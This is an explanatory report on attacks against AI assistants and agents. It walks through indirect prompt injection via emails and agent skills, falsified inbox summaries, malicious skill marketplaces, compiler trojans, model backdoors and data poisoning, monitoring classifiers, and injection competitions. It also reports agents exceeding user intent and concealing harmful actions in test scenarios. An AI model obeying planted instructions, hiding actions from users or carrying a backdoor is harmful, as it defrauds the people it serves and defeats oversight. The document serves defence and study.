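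### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Developers who hope for a complete fix for prompt injection often have SQL injection in mind. In that attack, which gave prompt injection its name, a visitor types part of a database command into a web form. Programmers stop it with a parameterised query, which keeps the site's command separate from the visitor's text.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In the NCSC's article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions in data, or mark the data for it, but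 this adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have fixed its compiler permanently, but the designer of an AI assistant should expect it to be fooled sometimes and should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to all its tools. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

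David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. A supplier can't read the office manager's other mail or send messages in her name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it is reading his notice. Applied strictly, the rule would have stopped EchoLeak. It would also interfere with the morning summary, because the assistant reads twenty messages together and none of the senders may see what the others wrote. The software could have the model summarise each message separately, but the assistant might then miss that two of them concern the same delivery.

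"Inherently" may prove too strong. *ASIDE* gave words in the data a different internal form from words in the instruction, so future models could have some of the distinction built in. Gruss also told Goldman that a new design might separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. But a model would still have to learn how to use the distinction, and however well it learned, it would not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

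Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of today's models. Its guidance for organisations recommends assuming that such attacks are inevitable and designing systems to contain them. Microsoft sells an assistant, so it has some interest in calling such failures inevitable, but the NCSC has no such interest and holds much the same view.

David C's larger fear is a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, if companies now build language models into most of their software with as little care as they took with databases. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer methods became the default only after a decade of stolen data.

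### How well the Trojan horse comparison fits

The EchoLeak email was disguised as routine correspondence. The company's own assistant fetched it and placed it among the company's documents, much as the Trojans hauled the horse up to their citadel.

The comparison to the Trojan horse is weaker for the horse's contents. The soldiers inside brought their own weapons, but text planted in an email is not a program and can sit in a mailbox for years without doing anything. If a model reads and follows the text, the assistant does all the searching and sending. In that respect the email is more like Sinon, who arrived unarmed and got the Trojans to breach their own wall.

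Planted text is also less predictable than a Trojan program. A program that copies files will normally do so whenever someone runs it under the same conditions, but planted text only makes an action more likely, and how much more depends on the model, the user's request and the surrounding text. Saxton's agents ignored all four instructions that reached them, while the email that OpenAI described worked half the time. Because the software usually picks each token partly at random, a message that fails once may work later on the same assistant.

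An injected instruction can work and still do no damage, for example if it only makes the system recommend tulips. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security effect, such as a leak or an action the user didn't intend.

An investigator can run a suspected Trojan program on an isolated computer and watch what it does, but a message planted for an AI assistant may cause harm even if an earlier trial was harmless. The assistant's permissions are easier to check, because the company can list them before any message arrives and withdraw those the assistant doesn't need.

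## How operators are deceived through their AI assistants

Even if the office manager's AI assistant can only read and summarise her mail, the attacker can still try to deceive her through it, because she can make payments herself.

Text planted in an email changes what an AI assistant tells the operator, who then acts on it because it came from the assistant. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, imagines a person who correctly handles a suspicious email by neither opening the attachment nor replying. When he later asks his assistant to summarise the inbox, it presents the request he ignored as an urgent recommendation.

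The summary also removes most of what might have made the reader suspicious. The office manager could have noticed a web address with one wrong letter, a clumsy greeting or a warning at the top of the original email, but the summary presents the attacker's request in the same neat sentences as the day's genuine business. Sinon had to win the Trojans' trust within hours, while an assistant may already have its user's trust after months of accurate summaries. The software developer Apollo Raines says in Arntz's article that people have learned to be wary of email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

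### Emails written for two readers

Attackers have begun to send emails that contain one lure for the person and another for the assistant. Barracuda, which sells email security, described hidden instructions to assistants in harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025). On 7 October 2026 it published an analysis of a campaign that combined such instructions with ordinary phishing.

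*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email that looked like internal correspondence because the sender's address matched the recipient's. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. It included a locked attachment and the password to open it, a common trick because security software often can't look inside a locked file. The email also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant, in case the person overlooked the message. This text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, and so send the person back to it.

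In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add an invented priority, a change to a supplier's payment details, to its summary. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims.

Sublime Security, another email security company, observed a more elaborate attempt on 22 October. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the recipients were typically financial controllers, who received invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The attackers posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company, forged earlier messages in the thread and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. These are ordinary invoice fraud tactics, and they rely on two of Cialdini's principles, authority and scarcity.

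The hidden text, which was new, told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with its invoice, to an accounts-payable address at the same company. Forwarding an invoice doesn't pay the attacker, but a clerk who received it from the financial controller's account might reasonably assume the controller had approved it. The attack could therefore deceive someone who doesn't use an AI assistant, and it would undermine the protection companies expect from a second approver.

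Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not mention any company that lost money.

Barracuda and Sublime saw attempts, but neither case comes with evidence of a loss. Attempts on assistants also seem to have been rare until recently. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had been seeing in real attacks were meant to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as harmless. Wescott, a researcher who had seen a few dozen emails in one week with hidden text meant to fool such tools, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls attacks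 on agents through email "fairly new".

The lack of known losses is only mildly reassuring, because a company that investigates a false payment will probably find an ordinary fraudulent email, and it may not have kept the summary that led the employee to act. But Barracuda and Sublime sell protection against these emails, so they have a reason to publicise them before anyone has lost money.

### A summary with the wrong invoice amount

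In August 2026 Ben Gibney of the security company Forcepoint tested how thoroughly planted text can falsify a summary. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the simple summariser he built for Microsoft Outlook, which passed each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. He compared two emails that looked virtually identical to the recipient. One also contained hidden text with a different invoice amount and date, and an instruction not to mention that text. In that email, the recipient could see 537 of the 1,009 characters that reached the model.

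Gibney decided in advance what would count as success and had each email summarized ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and the false date. They left out a deadline and a person's name that appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email. None mentioned the hidden text, so someone who read only the summary would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

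The ten-out-of-ten result is less conclusive than it sounds because Gibney had set the software to avoid random choices between tokens, so the ten runs were close to one run repeated ten times. He also used only one message and one model, and deliberately left out every recommended safeguard. A company therefore can't use the test to estimate how often its own assistant would produce a false summary.

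Commercial assistants have had related weaknesses. TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack* covers a demonstration against Gmail's email summaries. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* describes research in which instructions in an email sometimes changed Copilot's summary.

In September, Gibney led a second study. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers could alter the summary by forging content in an email thread, without needing hidden text or anything resembling a command. They prepared six test emails, some with the forged content in plain view and others with it hidden or far down the page.

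In the plain-view case, the model has arguably worked correctly, because it summarised what the email contains. A mail program could still help by checking whether the quoted messages ever passed through the user's mailbox, which a language model can't determine from the text alone.

### Automation bias

A false summary does harm only if the reader believes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers had studied it in aviation and medicine long before people used language models. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. Someone with twenty unread messages is in that position. Language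 models also explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). The office manager makes an error of commission if she follows an instruction in her summary to pay the attacker. She makes an error of omission if planted text causes the assistant to leave out a fraud warning from her bank and she never learns of it. She is less likely to discover the second error, because nothing in the summary prompts her to look.

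People don't always follow an AI system's advice, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. When an AI system's advice was wrong, 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets followed it. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But the experiment measured only errors of commission, and its participants had a decision to make and advice to weigh, whereas the office manager asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to weigh twenty messages.

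People seem much less prone to automation bias when they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that didn't find the bias, experts worked on tasks that fitted their jobs.

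This is fairly good news for the office manager, who knows her suppliers and is responsible for the payments. She might well notice an invoice for five times the usual amount. She would be less likely to notice a changed account number, since few people memorize their suppliers' account numbers.

It is also sensible to trust an assistant that is usually right. If its summaries have been accurate for six months, the office manager would waste time comparing every one with the original messages. But she built that trust mostly on days when nobody was attacking her. An attacker chooses the message and can test its wording beforehand on a similar assistant, so the assistant's accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how it will handle his message.

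Some design changes can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations of an AI's output can make people rely on it more, but that they help when checking the output is much easier than doing the whole task alone. An assistant could make checking easier by linking each item in a summary to the message behind it. People also rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before they see it. That works badly for summaries, because the office manager would have to read her inbox first, but it could work for a payment. She could enter the amount from the purchase order before the software showed her the assistant's figure.

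OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included attacks that exploit this trust in its first list of the ten main risks of AI agents, published in December 2025. It calls them "human-agent trust exploitation", a category that overlaps with the human-in-the-loop traps in "AI Agent Traps". OWASP (2025) says that confident, polished explanations misled operators into approving harmful actions. It presents the risks on its list as real experiences, but its one-sentence description of this one names no incident. *OWASP ASI09*, a glossary entry by PointGuard AI, which sells controls for agents, gives "helpful-assistant Trojans" and invoice fraud as examples.

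### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user to approve a risky action before they take it. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. Approval can stop an attack even after the model has followed a planted instruction, but only if the person considers each request, and users of coding agents may see a hundred requests in a day.

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

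Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently do read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

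People get into the habit of approving prompts because most are harmless and careful reading so rarely finds a dangerous one. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day, one in a thousand is dangerous, and each takes ten seconds to read properly. She would spend nearly three hours reading, over ten working days, for each dangerous request she found. If she approves prompts without reading them, she gets on with her work at once and almost never comes to harm. Anthropic calls the resulting habit approval fatigue.

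Some users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no dangerous effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

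Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the experiment probably understates how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, much like the online workers in the studies of automation bias. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, more than four-fifths of the testers approved an obviously dangerous command before they had much time to get tired.

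These testers also saw the dangerous command itself, but what an approval prompt shows can be influenced by an attacker as well.

### Fewer and better-informed approvals

People might make better decisions if agents asked them for approval less often and gave them more information. Claude Code's auto mode works partly this way. A classifier based on a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

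In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and because a model rather than a person graded the harm.

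These results show that a classifier can do better than people clicking through a long series of prompts. They don't show how well people do with only a few prompts, because no group in the experiment saw only important requests with better information. The 17% early in the session suggests that showing fewer prompts would not be enough without also improving the information in them.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. The company therefore did not consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

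Some people already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review himself.

An office could apply the same division to its mail. The assistant could sort messages and draft replies without asking, so that requests for approval would be rare enough to get the office manager's attention. For a change of bank details, the accounting software could show her the old and new account numbers side by side, and the supplier's phone number from the company's own file. Trent recommends keeping such changes under human control and confirming them with a call-back.

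## Plugins, software packages and models with hidden behaviour

The office manager's check on a change of bank details works only if her accounting software shows her the true account numbers. Someone who had written part of that software could make it show her false ones, which would be the same kind of Trojan horse as Anderson's text editor. An expert can read the program's code to look for a hidden function, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

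### Clean source code and a rigged compiler

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine code, which hardly anyone reads. In their 1974 evaluation of Multics, an operating system designed with security in mind, Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker can put a trap door (a backdoor) in the machine code alone, so that it doesn't appear in the source. But this trap door disappears the next time someone recompiles the program from its clean source.

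An attacker could avoid that by rigging the compiler to add the trap door whenever it translated a certain part of the operating system. The Multics compiler itself had to be compiled, so it could also add the hidden function to each new version of itself.

Karger and Schell only described the rigged compiler, but they planted simpler trap doors in Multics. One took about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. It did nothing unless a program supplied a secret 72-bit key, so ordinary users and testers would not set it off by accident. They made another one harmless, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, unknowingly distributed it to customers including the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when a security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error.

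Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had built the rigged compiler for Unix. He first changed the compiler's source so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler produced another rigged compiler whenever it compiled the clean source, even though the source of both programs contained no trace of the changes.

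Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not write entirely themselves, however closely they check the source. Nobody can follow that advice literally, since he thought an attacker could hide the same trick even in the hardware's built-in code. The lecture's subtitle more practically suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a partial technical defence against rigged compilers, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler. The resulting compiler should do the same job as the suspect one, although its machine code will differ. The tester then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler's machine code has not been tampered with, it should match this second output bit for bit. An attacker would need to have rigged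 both compilers in compatible ways to pass the test. But a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source and recognise anything harmful in it.

### Plugins written in plain language

Reading a program's source is harder when part of it is in English. Many agents can load skills, which are small packages that tell an agent how to do a particular job. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a document of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. When a skill's short description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full document into its context window. The office manager might install a skill that tells her assistant how her company files its invoices.

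A skill's manual is part of the program because the agent reads it and acts on it, whereas the manual for ordinary software doesn't affect what the software does. A sentence in a skill's manual can make the agent send a file to a stranger using tools it already has, without any malicious code. Unlike the supplier's notice in the office manager's inbox, a skill contains instructions the user wants the agent to follow. A model trained to ignore all instructions from outsiders would be safe from malicious skills, but it couldn't use legitimate ones.

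Tool descriptions can also hide malicious instructions. Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a plain-language description of what it does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tool provider that looks legitimate to the agent but steals data through instructions hidden in its descriptions. The model has to read a description to decide whether the tool is useful, so the text can influence the model even if it never uses the tool. A provider can also change the description after the user has approved the tool, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

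### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an intruder planted instructions in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources, presented as a cleaning job, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The intruder had obtained an access token that let him change the extension's public source code, and an automatic process included his change in version 1.84.0. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, said the malicious code reached customers but a syntax error kept it from running.

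404 Media broke the story. BleepingComputer reported at the time that the extension had nearly a million installs, but that total covers every version. The intruder claimed he wanted to expose "AI security theater", according to CyberInsider. AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

Thompson's advice to trust the people who write the software would not have protected anyone here. Programmers had good reason to trust Amazon, and the extension did come from Amazon, but the company had lost control over who could change it. Anderson described this kind of procedural weakness in 1972.

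### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. In early 2026, anyone with a text file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, its marketplace for skills, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi and his own OpenClaw agent checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and 335 of these apparently belonged to one campaign. They offered cryptocurrency trackers, summaries of YouTube videos and connections to Gmail. Their documentation looked professional but said the skill needed another program to work. That program stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On Windows it came in a password-protected file with the password supplied, a trick that Barracuda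 later saw in phishing emails.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The security team Antiy CERT had already counted at least 1,184 from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Nobody knows how many people installed the malicious skills. Snyk, another security company, saw 7,743 downloads for one that posed as ClawHub's own software, but the attackers had inflated their download counts to push their skills up the rankings, so the true number of victims could be far smaller.

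OpenClaw responded in early February by having VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, scan every skill. VirusTotal also uses a language model to analyse what each skill does. ClawHub now blocks skills that the scan judges malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans all skills daily. OpenClaw admitted that a skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do harm won't match any virus signature.

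Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that had got past the new checks between February and May. Two were password stealers that used much the same fake requirement as before. Another offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before each answer, it fetched a list of products from the publisher's server and instructed the agent to always use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the installed skill. An advertisement would have looked to the user like the assistant's own judgement. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. In June, it announced that it would add a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

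The financial adviser shows what is new about skills better than most of the malicious ones do. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) relied on a fake requirement. These skills delivered conventional malware, and the language model at most passed on or carried out the installation instructions. However, a few large campaigns account for most of the sample, so it is weak evidence of what other attackers might try.

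### Skills that became malicious after publication

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill and change it once people trust it. In July 2026 someone copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name, and the copy's skills appeared on another marketplace, skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that these skills were clean when they first gained installs on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious command to the skills' set-up guide, a secondary document that the agent was meant to open only when it needed to install Paperclip. That same day the skills reached number eight on the marketplace's list of trending skills.

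The command fetched a program that searched more than 100 places on the computer for passwords and access keys, then sent the attacker what it found. By 2 August the marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. This total covers several skills that referred to one another, and one user can account for many installs, so the number of victims is again unknown.

Zenity found the skills on 1 August while running a large batch through its analysis system for a conference talk. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub, which hosted the files, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may exist elsewhere.

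The same attacker had also published two ordinary software packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. After years of attacks, PyPI has a community of people and automated systems that check new packages. Skill marketplaces are much younger, and a reviewer who read only the main document of a Paperclip skill would have seen a legitimate task.

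### How well scanners find malicious skills

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Koi first counted 12% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious. The antivirus company ESET classed more than 3,000 of about 900,000 skills (about 0.3%) as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed only 157 among 98,380. Koi examined one marketplace during an attack campaign, which explains much of the gap, but researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) re-examined 157 supposedly malicious skills, probably the same ones, and could confirm only 95. Some of the others put users at risk but showed no sign of malicious intent.

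False alarms are a problem because most skills are harmless. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. More than a third of the alarms were therefore false, a worse result than it achieved on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. The detector was still useful, because 262 of the 400 were previously undisclosed skills in three marketplaces that already had their own security checks.

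Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. ClawHub's automated review had classified 206 of these as malicious.

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files, compared with known malware | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
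| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and the powers a skill asks for | 48.7% | 6.8% |

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Four-fifths of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner, and about a quarter of the 206 malicious skills were flagged by none.

These percentages are not true detection rates, because a language model made the final judgement after seeing the scanners' results, and people did not check it for this study. SkillSpector also often flags skills for being powerful rather than deceptive. It gave the highest risk score to one skill that openly copied the user's meeting notes to local files, which ClawHub reasonably judged clean. But the low overlap is strong evidence that a marketplace relying on any one of these scanners would miss much of what the others find.

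### Triggers and payloads in trained models

The hidden function can also be in the language model itself. A model consists largely of parameters, called weights, which many developers publish for anyone to download. Weights are harder to inspect than Thompson's compiler because no human-readable source code sets out the model's behaviour line by line.

Machine-learning researchers use the terms "trojan" and "backdoored model" for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. The trigger is the input that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the model then does. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it can pass ordinary tests. Karger and Schell's trap door worked the same way, with its secret key as the trigger.

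In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration of a backdoor in an image-recognition system. They trained the system on photographs of American road signs, including some mislabelled photographs of signs with a small sticker. The system recognised ordinary signs well, but it mistook most stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. After the researchers retrained it on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. A company that downloads a model and adapts it to its own work may therefore keep a backdoor that someone else put there.

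In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, including one in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived, especially in the largest models, and the search for bad behaviour seemed to teach some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist through safety training but doesn't show that it is common. Chu reports that by 2025 a benchmark called BackdoorLLM covered eight methods of planting backdoors in language models.

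### Instructions in the input and behaviour in the weights

Prompt injection and backdoors can have the same result, such as a stolen invoice, but they need different remedies. An injected instruction is in the context window, so deleting the email that carried it, and any notes the agent made from it, removes the cause. A backdoor is in the model's weights, so it remains in every conversation, for every user, until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

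The attackers also need different kinds of access. To plant an instruction, an attacker needs only the office manager's email address. To plant a backdoor, he has to influence the training data, get into the developer's systems or persuade people to download a model he has altered. He also has to get the trigger in front of the model, which he could do by email. The trigger might be an unusual phrase that contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would not flag it.

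A malicious skill is text in the context window and leaves the model unchanged, but it is loaded again whenever the agent needs that skill. Uninstalling the skill removes the text but does not remove programs the skill has already installed or recover passwords it has already sent out.

### The study of 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however much text a model trains on, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

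Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would answer normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

One hundred poisoned documents didn't reliably plant the hidden behaviour, but 250 did at every model size tested, and almost anyone could write that many web pages. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the total.

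The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure, but it is also a very simple behaviour. Their main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to insert security flaws or leak data, or that the number stays the same for the much larger models people use today. The models in the experiment also had none of the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might weaken a backdoor. An attacker who publishes 250 pages also may not know whether a developer will collect them or filter them out.

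### Searching a model for a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to find it by trying inputs. Karger and Schell's 72-bit key had about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values, so trying them all at a billion per second would take around 150,000 years. Detection methods therefore look for traces that the backdoor leaves inside the model.

One way to detect a backdoor is to monitor the model's hidden states while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained simple probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and the probes distinguished triggered from normal behaviour with scores above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a probe can detect a backdoor when its trigger appears, but a buyer can't use it to confirm beforehand that a model has no backdoor. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend on how they had planted these backdoors.

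*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that can detect a backdoored model without knowing the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and recovered working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

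Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. Even a small error rate matters on a site that hosts many models. If a site had a million models and 100 contained a backdoor, a scanner that found 88% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would produce 88 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

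The scanner's misses matter because an attacker can run a published scanner on his own model before releasing it. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model over the internet can't run it and has to rely on the developer's checks, much as Thompson's readers had to rely on whoever supplied their compiler.

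## How often the attacks succeed in tests and in real use

A company that can't inspect a closed language model's weights can still test the model by planting instructions where it will read them and counting how often it follows them. Researchers and AI developers run such tests on a large scale. Their results for a single model can differ widely because they measure different things. In one competition, 0.5% of all attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked, while the chance that at least one of 100 strong attacks on the same model works is 63%.

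### How testers build a test

Someone testing the office manager's assistant would start with an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's messages. The tester would then choose a place that an attacker could reach, such as the text of one message, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining an invoice. To decide whether the attack had succeeded, the tester could use a program that checks whether the assistant sent the invoice to the attacker's address, or a language model that reads the record of the assistant's actions.

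AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early and influential test of this kind. It gave agents 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and chat workspace, and combined these with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Programs checked the outcome, for instance whether money had left the account. It was designed to let others add new attacks, because a fixed list soon goes out of date as developers train their models to resist those attacks.

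A test that records only whether an attack succeeded can miss important differences in how the agent behaved. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCanary* that an agent may avoid harm without recognising the attack, recognise the attack and cause harm anyway, or stay safe by refusing the whole task. An assistant that tried to obey the attacker but couldn't find the invoice would count as secure in most tests. They therefore scored twelve models separately on whether harm occurred, whether the agent noticed the attack and whether it finished the user's task. Agents that caused no harm had often failed to notice the attack. Some of them were presumably lucky, and a slightly different attack might have worked.

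### The 2026 competition

People competing for money are likely to invent better attacks than a fixed list contains. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 different attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

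The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, banking or running a smart home. In 15, it worked on software, and in eight, it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controlled part of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the participant had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its answer.

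An attack normally had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then assessed whether the agent's answer to the user concealed both the action and the planted instruction. Seven scenarios used only the program, so attacks in them did not have to be concealed.

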